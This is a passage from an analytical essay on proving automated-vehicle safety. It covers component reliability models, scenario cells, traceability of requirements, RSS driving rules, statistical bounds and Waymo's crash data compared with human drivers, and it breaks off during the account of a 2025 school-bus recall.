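The partly blocked lane is much more serious. Another vehicle has stopped between two lanes, and the vehicle ahead steers around it. In the example's fleet data, this happens once every 50 hours. If the system never reacted, it would cause 2 × 10⁻³ deaths per hour. To keep that rate below 1 × 10⁻⁹, the system can fail in at most one encounter in two million. Demonstrating this with the complete car would take about two million successful trials.

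Werling and colleagues therefore estimate the reliability of the system's parts and use it to calculate the reliability of the whole. The camera, lidar and radar detect obstacles separately, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In an example with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 out of 1,000. A cautious estimate adds one to the failures and two to the trials, which gives failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two of them miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If the developer tested only the system as a whole, reaching that estimate would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many trials.

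Most of this saving comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. If spray from the road blinded two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the failure probability would be ten times as high. The full method therefore involves looking for influences shared by several sensors and including them in the model.

For the blocked lane, a simulation draws speeds, detection distances and other quantities from the fitted distributions 100,000 times and calculates how each encounter ends. The probability of severe injury or worse is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, assuming the scenario occurs once every 50 hours. The hourly risk from this one scenario is about seven times the budget for the entire system. Its 95% interval of ± 0.22 × 10⁻⁶ covers only the simulation's random error and treats the assumed frequency as exact.

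The simulated encounters also show the cause. At higher speeds, the sensors detect the obstacle later and the car needs more room to stop. Lowering the top speed would make the system much less useful. Because vehicles tend to get stuck between lanes when the neighbouring lane is congested, the engineers in the example instead limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in that lane. They set this limit to keep the risk within the budget.

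The final total leaves out software faults, because there is no generally accepted way to calculate their probability. BMW relies on the development rules of ISO 26262 to prevent them. The total also excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. Werling and colleagues concede that developers may overlook hazard scenarios, and they want the company to monitor the fleet for signs of any they missed.

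### Cells and contracts

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) doubt that developers can usually build a sound statistical model of a whole automated vehicle, and their paper, *CUBICS*, starts from a single component. *CUBICS* divides the ODD into cells, such as "fog at dawn or dusk", by combining weather, light and other conditions. Each component that relies on machine learning gets a contract, with assumptions about how often each cell occurs and a guarantee for each cell about how well the component works there.

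The guarantees change as evidence comes in. After *r* successes and *s* failures in a cell, the expected success rate is (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), if the developer initially assumes that success and failure are equally likely. The uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), which starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as results accumulate. If the vehicle estimates an 80% chance that the weather is clear and a 20% chance that it is foggy, a failure adds 0.8 to *s* in the clear cell and 0.2 in the foggy cell.

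Herd and colleagues tested the method on a program that detects people in photographs of traffic:

| Conditions | People detected | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

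Weighting the cells by how often they occur gives the same overall success rate, 0.653, because the weights come from the same images. But the uncertainty is 21 times as high, because it now reflects the sparse evidence in some cells and doubt about how common each cell is.

The overall rate is a poor indicator of problems in a rare cell. The program misses three out of four people in fog at dawn or dusk, yet even if 5% of people appeared in those conditions, instead of about 0.1%, the overall rate would fall only from 0.653 to 0.633. An engineer can see the problem in the cell's own rate and either exclude such fog from the ODD or collect more images of it.

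These rates are not probabilities of harm because, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge, their method counts all missed people alike. Missing a distant, half-hidden person in one photograph is much less serious than missing someone about to step into the road. To get from detection to injuries per hour, a developer would have to link the contract for detection to contracts for planning and braking. Herd and colleagues explain how this could work in principle but leave it for future work.

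Dividing results by conditions also helps when a developer combines components. Suppose that two sensors each miss 1% of pedestrians. If they fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian in one case in 10,000. But if all the misses happen in fog, which is present 5% of the time, each sensor misses 20% of pedestrians there. Both then miss the same pedestrian in 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 of all cases, or one in 500, even if they fail independently in fog. Werling and colleagues likewise tell developers to split the data when they can identify a common cause.

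The main disagreement is over how much a developer should put into one model. BMW's method follows each hazard scenario from the sensors to the injury, so its results are in the right unit for the weighted sum. It has worked for a system with a narrow ODD, which is some evidence against the view that integrated models are impractical. The doubts of Herd and colleagues apply more strongly to a vehicle that drives everywhere in a city, which would need many more such models with more shared influences between them. CUBICS avoids the large model, but like any fine division of the ODD, it would leave most cells with little or no evidence. Situations that the cells do not cover have no effect on the result.

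## Traceability, and why generalising weakens it

A single rate for the whole domain, such as one harmful event in 11 million hours, can help someone decide whether to deploy a fleet. It is of little use to the engineers who have to repair the software after a vehicle hits a child beside a parked van, because it does not show which requirement, test or assumption was wrong.

Engineers use the word "traceability" for two tasks. Requirement tracing starts with a law, or a need of someone the vehicle affects, and follows it to the requirements engineers derive from it, and then to the tests of those requirements. Evidence tracing starts with a risk figure and goes back to the crashes, near misses, simulations and assumptions it is based on.

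A developer can manage either task without the other. There may be a documented reason for every requirement on a vehicle but no estimate of how many people it will injure. A developer may also have calculated a fleet's crash rate from a complete list of crashes, even though nobody can explain why the vehicles pass parked vans at 40 km/h.

### What tracing is for

After the crash beside the van, the engineers mostly need requirement tracing, for example to find out why a requirement allowed 40 km/h on that street. A reviewer who doubts the figure of one harmful event in 11 million hours needs evidence tracing, which can show, for example, whether the near misses behind that figure were all recorded on daytime drives.

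Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, explain that under German and European liability law a vehicle has a design defect if an average user cannot use it safely for its intended purpose. The researchers therefore consider it important that manufacturers can trace how they specified the vehicle's behaviour. Records of this process could presumably also help an injured person's lawyer.

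Standards differ in how much tracing they require. ISO 15288, a general standard for systems engineering, requires traceability documentation for every process it defines. It is less clear what ISO 21448 requires. Nolte and Maurer read it as making traceability merely desirable, while Salem and colleagues, who include Nolte and Maurer, write that it explicitly requires traceability of the specification and design.

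Even a complete set of links may not lead to a risk figure. In *Risk Management Core*, Salem and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 does not state the level of accepted risk behind its ASIL ratings, or how much each safety measure must reduce risk. An engineer can trace a braking requirement back to an ASIL D rating, but cannot trace that rating to a number of injuries that society has agreed to tolerate.

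### From a traffic law to a stop

Salem and colleagues developed the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, a method of requirement tracing. It distinguishes "norm behaviour", which is expected in general on legal, social and ethical grounds, from "target behaviour", which the vehicle should show in a particular scenario. Norm behaviour can be vague or contradictory, so developers have to interpret it, and the method requires them to record how they did.

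The worked example starts from section 26 of the German Road Traffic Regulation and borrows four steps from the way German lawyers assess a case:

1. Ask the legal question. Which duties does the driver have under section 26 in this scenario?
2. Collect the rules. Drivers must let pedestrians cross if they foreseeably intend to use a crosswalk, and an administrative guideline specifies the markings that a valid crosswalk needs.
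3. Apply the rules. The scenario contains the markings, the blue crosswalk sign and a pedestrian nearby. The analysts assume that a pedestrian who is near the crosswalk intends to use it.
4. State the result. The driver must approach at moderate speed and stop if necessary.

Engineers then enter the facts and rules into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and their relations. A program uses it to infer the right manoeuvre and to check the rules for contradictions. Consistent rules can still be wrong, so legal experts must also judge whether the behaviour complies with the law.

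The assumption in step 3 failed when a pedestrian crossed beside the crosswalk instead of on it. Because the analysts had recorded the assumption, they could find and change it. They dropped the condition about the pedestrian's exact position. German court decisions supported this change, since some had allowed pedestrians to cross without using the markings.

The new rule covers both scenarios but is vaguer about what counts as an intention to cross. The vehicle now stops for everyone standing on the pavement near a crosswalk, which could include people waiting for a bus. Salem and colleagues expect the next version to use posture as well. That would make the rule more precise again, but it would add another assumption about how posture relates to intention.

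They criticise researchers who translate traffic law directly into formal logic, because the translation hides the assumptions it requires. For instance, a formula might define "near" as within 3 metres without recording why. A link from the formula to section 26 would not help an engineer who needed to know whether 3 metres was reasonable.

The example covers only two scenarios and an excerpt from one country's traffic code, and the researchers entered the scenarios by hand. It is good evidence that recorded assumptions make errors easier to find, but not that a developer could maintain such records for a whole city.

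### From a hidden pedestrian to the training data

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, follow the parked-cars scenario down to the data used for machine learning. Their example is hypothetical:

| Link | Content |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder needs | The vehicle obeys the traffic code and causes less total risk than human drivers in comparable conditions |
| Hazardous behaviour | It stays in its lane at a speed that leaves too little room to brake |
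| Safety goal | It must not collide with vulnerable road users |
| Gap in the specification | The specification does not mention hidden areas that can contain pedestrians |
| Required ability | The vehicle responds to hidden pedestrians and other vulnerable road users |
| Data requirement | The training data contain labelled hidden areas |

After a crash, an engineer could start at the bottom of the table and work upwards. If the training data contained no labelled hidden areas, the engineer could use the chain to find out why they were needed and which safety goal the omission affected.

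The need for less total risk than human drivers, however, does not affect any row below the first. Nolte and colleagues leave out the risk assessment because they only want to illustrate the links, so no row includes a limit on how often the vehicle may fail to respond to a hidden pedestrian. Setting that limit would be difficult. They write that breaking down whole-vehicle measures into pass/fail criteria remains a challenge, and that nobody has yet established a comprehensive way to connect specifications, test results and field data.

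Nolte and Maurer model the same scenario in SysML, a diagram language for systems engineering, and link the pedestrian in the diagram to the general public as a stakeholder. They conclude that developers cannot capture all relevant scenarios at design time, so they must balance context-specific and context-agnostic requirements.

A context-specific requirement might limit the vehicle to 30 km/h beside parked vans on streets near schools. The reason for this requirement is easy to trace, but the requirement does not apply to a child behind a hedge. A context-agnostic requirement might be that the vehicle can always stop before it reaches anyone who might emerge from a hidden area. This covers the van, the hedge and cases that nobody thought of.

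But the general requirement is strict. With the braking figures used for the parked-cars scenario, a vehicle that has to stop within 5 metres can drive at no more than about 20 km/h. It would have to pass every parked car at that speed, even on roads where people rarely step out. A developer who wants to allow higher speeds on some roads has to specify which ones and why, and the requirement then depends on context again.

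### Why a claim about the whole domain loses its links

Salem and colleagues write that generalisability and traceability "are trade-off decisions", but they do not spell out the argument. It could run as follows:

1. A claim about the whole domain covers more than the tested cases, so the developer has to pool results, extrapolate from them or abstract from their details.
2. Pooling, extrapolation and abstraction each drop links to particular cases.
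3. A finding that keeps its links also keeps its context and assumptions, which limit where it applies.
4. Wider claims are therefore harder to trace to particular cases.

Pooling combines results that may not describe the same thing. According to Favaro and colleagues, Waymo predicts a new software version's collision rate using data from driverless trips with earlier versions, test drives with a specialist on board, and simulations. The new version has not yet driven on the road without a specialist, so it has no driverless crash record of its own.

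Extrapolation weakens traceability further. Favarò and colleagues say in a footnote that aggregate rates may not be traceable to individual events, because estimation processes such as extrapolation can make it infeasible to evaluate the vehicle's behaviour in each event. For example, an extreme value model estimates a collision rate from near misses, so there are no collisions to investigate.

Abstraction replaces individual cases with a description that fits many of them. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* points out that a scenario class usually contains infinitely many concrete scenarios. A verdict on the class therefore cannot include a record of every case it covers.

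The statement "The vehicle stopped from 40 km/h for a child 1.2 metres tall, 20 metres ahead, under street lamps" describes a single run. It is easy to trace but applies to very little. Removing the child's height makes the statement more general but assumes that height does not matter. Each further omission adds a similar assumption.

The premise that pooling must lose the links to individual results is the most doubtful, because a developer could pool a thousand results and keep a record of each one. But even with perfect records, the pooled claim can be much stronger than any claim about the cases that went into it.

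### What three million encounters can establish

Suppose a vehicle has had three million independent encounters, sampled as they occur in real driving, without a failure. As with crash-free miles, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* encounters is about 3/*n*, so the developer can be 95% confident that the vehicle fails in fewer than one encounter in a million.

Now suppose an engineer wants to know about a particular class within the same data:

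| Claim about | Encounters | Upper bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| All encounters | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One of 100 equally common classes | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A class that makes up 1 in 100,000 encounters | 30 | About 1 in 10 |

The bound for one of the 100 classes is a hundred times weaker because all the remaining failures could lie in that class. To establish a bound of one in a million for each class, the developer would need 300 million encounters. The three million encounters provide almost no evidence about the rare class in the last row.

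If there have been failures, equal totals can conceal different problems. Consider two versions of the software, each with ten million encounters and invented results:

| Class | Encounters | Failures, version A | Failures, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 9,000,000 | 9 | 9 |
| Cut-ins | 900,000 | 90 | 9 |
| Hidden pedestrians | 100,000 | 1 | 82 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100 | 100 |

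Both versions fail once in 100,000 encounters overall. Version A is worst at cut-ins, where it fails once in 10,000 encounters, and version B is worst at hidden pedestrians, where it fails about once in 1,200. An engineer who knew only the overall rate could not tell which part of the software to repair. *ScenarioCharacterization* (2026), which presents a toolkit for sorting recorded traffic, similarly points out that splitting performance by scenario difficulty exposes failures that aggregate measures hide.

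In this case, traceability also makes it easier to extend a finding to a new domain. In a city with twice as many hidden pedestrians and otherwise identical traffic, version A would have 101 failures and version B would have 182. The developer can predict these numbers only by tracing the totals to their classes.

Comparisons between simulation and the road have the same weakness. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* proposes a test of whether the two give similar failure rates. In its example, 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 58 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.9%) end in a near miss, and the simulator passes with a tolerance of 2 percentage points. But the paper warns that a simulator with a similar rate may still detect very different failures.

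### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Software testers make a related distinction between debug testing, which looks for defects so that programmers can remove them, and operational testing, which assesses how reliable the software already is (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998, *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*). Operational testing depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use, while debug testing tends to ignore it.

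A debug test that fails is highly traceable, because the engineers have the exact scenario and can run it again. But they cannot turn a collection of such failures directly into a failure rate. If they simulate 1,000 encounters with low sun and dark clothing and the vehicle fails in 30, they cannot conclude that it fails in 3% of encounters on the road. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) likewise argues that an unweighted count of a language model's bugs does not directly support a claim about its reliability.

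Some faults hardly affect reliability. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* cites a study by E. Adams of large IBM systems, in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning each would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. A team could repair dozens of them and leave the system about as unreliable as before.

The paper also adapts a model from Frankl and colleagues to driving. In this model, a single fault makes the vehicle fail in a fraction *q* of encounters, and engineers repair it completely if any test reveals it. The expected probability of failure after testing is therefore *q* multiplied by the probability that every test misses the fault. This result follows from the formulas for random and partition testing.

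With 10,000 tests and 100 classes, the outcome depends on where the fault lies:

| Class that contains the fault | Share of the class that fails | Chance of finding it with tests sampled from driving | Chance of finding it with 100 tests per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 encounters | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 5 encounters | 0.1% | 86% | 10% |

Testing by class is much better at finding the fault in the rare class, but sampling from driving is much better for the fault in the common class, which causes 20 times as many failures on the road. A developer who tested only by class might therefore document in detail how the rare fault arose and repair it, but miss the common fault, which injures more people.

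The model assumes that every repair works and introduces no new faults, so it makes both methods look better than they are. It still shows why a developer should not expect a set of tests chosen for one purpose to provide both a good list of faults and a good estimate of the risk.

### A sum with every term recorded

A developer could arguably generalise without losing traceability. The exposure-weighted sum gives a figure for the whole domain, and the developer could store the recordings, simulations and assumptions behind every term. If the total turned out to be wrong, an engineer could look for the term that caused the error.

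This objection is partly right, because a general figure can be traceable. Better tools are also making such records more practical. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe the European project SUNRISE, which developed a way to search different scenario databases through a single access point. Another project, SYNERGIES, is to extend this so that users can trace how scenarios were selected and measure how well they cover the ODD.

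But recording every term can make the total bound much weaker. In the earlier example of three million encounters without a failure, the bound for each of the 100 classes is 1 in 10,000. If the developer weights each bound by its class's 1% share of encounters and adds them up, the bound for the whole domain is also 1 in 10,000. The pooled calculation gave 1 in 1,000,000 from the same data.

The sum is so cautious because it combines the worst failure rate that each class's own data allow. A vehicle that failed once in 10,000 encounters would have failed about 300 times in the three million encounters, so the pooled data rule out that combination. The developer will therefore want to cite the pooled bound, which is valid but doesn't show how the remaining risk divides among the classes.

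A statistical model could tighten the bounds for individual classes by assuming that similar classes have similar failure rates. This may well be sensible, but anyone tracing the estimate for a rare class would find that it rests mostly on this assumption and on only a few encounters from the class itself.

Some terms, such as the one for unknown classes, have no events behind them. Favarò and colleagues note that they can map the path from a triggering condition to harm only for known hazards. The developer can still record how it estimated the unknown risk. A reviewer can then challenge the estimate, but cannot check it against the missing scenarios.

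### Driving rules that apply everywhere

Formal driving rules are a better counterexample, because they apply to every situation of a certain kind and anyone can inspect the reasoning. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They describe it as an interpretable, "white-box" model for safety assurance.

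One of its rules sets the minimum gap to a vehicle ahead. Let *v* be the speed of the following vehicle and *w* the speed of the one ahead. The follower takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The vehicle ahead brakes at no more than *B*. The gap must be at least

*d* = *v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*),

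or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the follower covers in the worst case, and the last is the shortest distance in which the vehicle ahead can stop.

If both vehicles travel at 100 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 3 m/s², *b* = 6 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is about 37 metres. The same formula works at any speed, and an engineer can trace the 37 metres to a short list of assumptions.

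*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to formalise RSS and prove that it prevents longitudinal collisions (those along the lane). The method also connects the proof to testing through software monitors, derived from the model, that measure how well a simulation agrees with it. Engineers can then feed counterexamples from the simulation back into the model. Within the model, the result is both general and traceable.

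The proof is correct, but its assumptions can be false on the road. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the minimum gap rises to about 47 metres, so a follower that keeps 40 metres may hit it. If the vehicle ahead hits a stationary truck, it stops in a shorter distance than any braking would allow.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) states the condition behind RSS, which is that there would be no accidents if all cars followed the rules. Human drivers will not always follow them, and a vehicle whose camera overlooks a car cannot keep the right distance from it. To find out how often such failures happen, the developer needs data from the operational domain, which brings back all the problems of sampling and pooling.

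Choosing the assumptions also requires context. The standard IEEE 2846 defines a minimum set of assumptions for models like RSS, but Salem and colleagues point out that it covers only the physics of motion and leaves open how the ODD should affect the choice. A value of *B* that is right for trucks on a motorway may be wrong for sports cars. RSS therefore moves much of the problem from the rule to its parameters, where it is at least easier to see.

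### How much of the conflict is unavoidable

The proof about RSS suggests that a claim can be both general and traceable, and so does a simple imaginary case. If a domain consisted of exactly a million concrete scenarios, and the vehicle behaved the same way each time a scenario was repeated, a developer could run them all and keep the results. The claim "the vehicle passes everywhere in this domain" would be completely general, and each part of it could be traced to a test.

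On real roads, the obstacles are mostly practical. There are too many scenarios to run, some classes of scenario are too rare to sample, and both the traffic and the software keep changing. Better records and more tests can reduce the conflict between generalisation and traceability. A narrower ODD can also help, because the developer then has fewer classes to divide the evidence between.

But part of the conflict is logical. If a claim covers an encounter that nobody has observed, the developer can trace it only to other encounters and to the assumption that they are similar enough. More testing reduces the claim's reliance on that assumption but can't eliminate it as long as the claim extends beyond the tests.

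## Whether a low overall crash rate is enough

A developer who cannot trace a claim about the whole domain back to single events may reply that this hardly matters if the fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers would. This is the net risk argument. It has four premises:

1. Analysts know the fleet's crash rate.
2. The human benchmark describes comparable driving.
3. The fleet's rate will stay about the same.
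4. If the fleet causes less total harm than human drivers would, its risk is acceptable.

The first three claims are factual, and Waymo has published enough data to test them. The fourth is a moral and legal claim, and driving more miles cannot settle it.

### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo reports on its public data hub that its vehicles drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It also reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo includes crashes that were other people's fault and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its vehicle.

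The counts below follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The ranges assume that crashes occur independently and that the benchmark is exact.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

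The figure for serious injuries looks best but is based on only three crashes, and two more crashes would have lowered it to 91%. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time, so even one unresolved case could matter.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Koopman and Widen put the US average at about one death per 74 million miles, which works out to 3.7 deaths over 271.3 million miles. Drivers with that average would have two deaths or fewer over that distance about 29% of the time, so a count of two would not show that the fleet was safer. The national average is also only a rough guide to these five areas.

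The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The first premise is therefore well supported for injuries in general, but not yet for deaths.

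### The credibility paradox

Crash records for human drivers are also incomplete, since many drivers who scrape another car never call the police. Favaro and colleagues cite a US estimate that 24.3% of injury crashes and 59.7% of crashes with only property damage go unreported. Companies with automated fleets must report much smaller incidents to the federal regulator, and their vehicles' sensors help detect them.

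Suppose human drivers have 100 minor crashes over some distance, but police records include only 40 of them. An automated fleet that has 60 over the same distance and reports them all has 40% fewer crashes than the human drivers, but appears to have 50% more when compared with the police records.

Crash records for human drivers are most reliable for severe crashes, but a safe fleet has too few of these for a precise rate. The fleet's data are most reliable for minor crashes, where the human data are worst. Favaro and colleagues call this mismatch the "credibility paradox".

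Analysts can correct for crashes that human drivers don't report by adjusting either the human count or the fleet count. IIHS adjusted the fleet count by removing crashes that a person would probably not have reported. This left 22% of the 736 crashes that vehicles from Waymo and other companies had on public roads with the automation engaged. Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 of the remaining crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had.

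Waymo instead raises the human crash rate, using a newer estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The choice of estimate makes little difference. With the older figure of 24.3%, the fleet would have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and with no correction about 74% fewer. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes, which probably makes its fleet look slightly worse than it is.

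Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles would matter more. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts how many of its own vehicles crash, so the fleet's rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would overstate the fleet's relative risk by nearly 80%.

### How the benchmark depends on place, road and driver

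Even a complete record of human crashes is a poor benchmark if it comes from much easier or harder streets. Waymo uses crash and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own vehicles drive most. The results for injury crashes per million miles vary widely:

| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
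| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Human drivers' crash rates differ between cities much more than Waymo's do. Compared with the Phoenix benchmark, Waymo's San Francisco rate would be only 66% lower. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the benchmark's injury crashes. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be about 73%.

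IIHS ranks the cities differently from Waymo. It finds 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively few miles. These figures include crashes without injuries and end in 2024, so they may not match Waymo's. They are still a reason to be more cautious about the result for any single city than about the total.

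The type of road also matters. Koopman and Widen cite Pennsylvania figures in which the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, the state's turnpike. Suppose a fleet has the same death rate as human drivers on each of these two types of road and drives half its miles on each. An analyst who compared the fleet's average rate with the human rate on the dangerous roads would conclude that the fleet was about 40% safer.

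Waymo avoids this error by comparing surface streets only, because it has driven few miles on freeways, so the 82% figure is not evidence about freeway driving. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk or looking at a phone. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) points out that UN and European rules define unreasonable risk by comparison with a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. However, the fleet's injury rate is 18% of the average, so it would also be lower than that of careful drivers unless their rate is less than about a fifth of the average.

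The average human driver also has an older car. Koopman and Widen warn of a "risk subsidy", in which the safety gained from a new vehicle's automatic emergency braking hides the harm done by a poor computer driver. Some evidence from Waymo counts against a large subsidy there. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, found that Waymo's fleet had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

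Robotaxis often travel empty, which could also bias the comparison because there are fewer people on board to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%. The second premise holds well enough for injuries on surface streets in these five areas, since no plausible correction would remove a difference this large.

### Whether the rate will last

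Waymo pools all its driverless miles, whichever software the vehicles were running, because it says dividing them by release would leave too few for reliable statistics. According to Quartz (2026), the total through March was over 220 million miles, so about 50 million, nearly a fifth of the pooled miles, date from April to June. Recent software therefore contributes a large share of the data, but the 82% is not specific to the version now on the road.

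An increase in the rate of serious crashes would be hard to notice. At its average rate so far, the fleet would have about 0.6 serious crashes in the 50 million miles it drives in three months. If new software doubled that rate, there would still be a one in three chance of no serious crash in that time.

A defective update could also affect the whole fleet at once, and Koopman and Widen add that a power cut that disables traffic lights could do the same. The usual confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, and such failures would violate that assumption.

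At the fleet's recent pace of roughly half a million miles a day, a faulty update would have to cause serious crashes at more than 30 times the human rate for two weeks to outweigh the 55 that Waymo has avoided so far. But a much milder fault could still make the fleet less safe than human drivers for as long as it lasted.

The third premise also has to hold in new places. The crash comparison covers five operating areas, but Waymo had 13 by November 2026, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

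Even a lasting low crash rate does not guarantee less total harm, because robotaxis may add traffic. The effect depends on how much human driving they replace, so Waymo is not quite right to argue that they could cause a net increase in crashes only if they raised the total distance driven by people and robotaxis by more than 80%. With an 82% lower rate, about 5.6 robotaxi miles cause as many injury crashes as one human mile. If every 2 robotaxi miles replace one human mile, injury crashes still fall by about 64% on the affected trips. But if the passengers would otherwise have taken a train, each robotaxi mile adds a little road risk.

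### Whether less total harm makes the risk acceptable

Waymo doesn't claim that its crash statistics show its vehicles are safe enough, because it makes that judgement before release. Koopman and Widen consider lower total harm necessary but not sufficient, and have three main objections to relying on it alone.

A lower crash total can hide a shift of risk to vulnerable people. The researcher Noah Goodall doubted that people would accept an automated vehicle that saved 1,000 car occupants but killed 100 more pedestrians. Waymo's data show no such shift. Its fleet had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than the benchmark, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

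However, Koopman and Widen's list of vulnerable groups also includes children, road workers and people with disabilities, and Waymo's tables have no separate rows for these three groups. An increase in injuries to road workers could easily be too small to noticeably change a total of 183 crashes.

Their second objection concerns negligence. In one of their examples, a computer driver runs a red light while the owner sleeps, and kills a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A human driver who did this would probably be guilty of negligence, however good their record. Koopman and Widen want to hold the computer driver to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible.

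They also reject the opposite practice, in which a company leaves out crashes that were mostly someone else's fault. They think a fleet should do better than human drivers both in the crashes it causes and in all crashes. Waymo's figures meet the second condition. Waymo considers fault a legal question and does not assign it on its data hub, but it cites the insurance studies as evidence on liability. Front-to-rear crashes make up 88 of the 183 injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction for this type is only 48%. The published totals do not show how many of the 88 began with a Waymo vehicle braking unnecessarily.

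The third objection is that some harm follows a pattern that engineers could remove at reasonable cost. If vehicles repeatedly crash at emergency scenes, the public will probably demand a repair before anyone knows whether human drivers do worse there. Similarly, the main tool of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the recall, which usually targets a specific defect and can happen even when the overall crash rate is good.

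Nolte and colleagues think that Koopman and Widen's criticism of "net harm" overlooks how broad existing definitions of risk are. If harm includes violations of things people value, such as obeying the law, then an illegal manoeuvre can count as harm even when nobody gets hurt. On this view, analysts can still add up harms, but they need to include more kinds. But someone would then have to decide how many illegal manoeuvres are as bad as one broken leg, which seems at least as controversial as treating the law as a separate constraint.

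Supporters of early deployment reply that refusing a net improvement also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which modelled introducing automated vehicles when they were only slightly safer than human drivers. In the model, this prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Koopman and Widen say the study popularised a threshold of 10% better than human drivers. Waymo's margin is much larger. If human drivers had driven the fleet's miles from April to June 2026, they would have had about 155 more injury crashes than Waymo's vehicles did, assuming the average rates applied.

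Koopman and Widen answer that an early benefit is only a prediction. When they wrote, robotaxi companies each claimed one to three million miles, far too few to measure a death rate. They object to exposing people to extra risk now for safety improvements that may come late or never. They also expect avoidable, repeated failures to reduce public trust in the industry even if total harm falls.

The first part of this answer is now weaker for Waymo, because its reduction in injuries has been measured. It still applies to deaths, and to companies with little driving experience. The second part does not depend on mileage. The RAND argument is much stronger against withdrawing a whole fleet than against restricting it where it fails. If a city kept the vehicles away from school buses for a month, it would lose only the safety benefit of the trips this ruled out.

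### Vehicles that passed stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and stay stopped, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo vehicles repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what others would do. As a result, the software could wrongly classify a vehicle waiting for a school bus as being in the way and needing to move.

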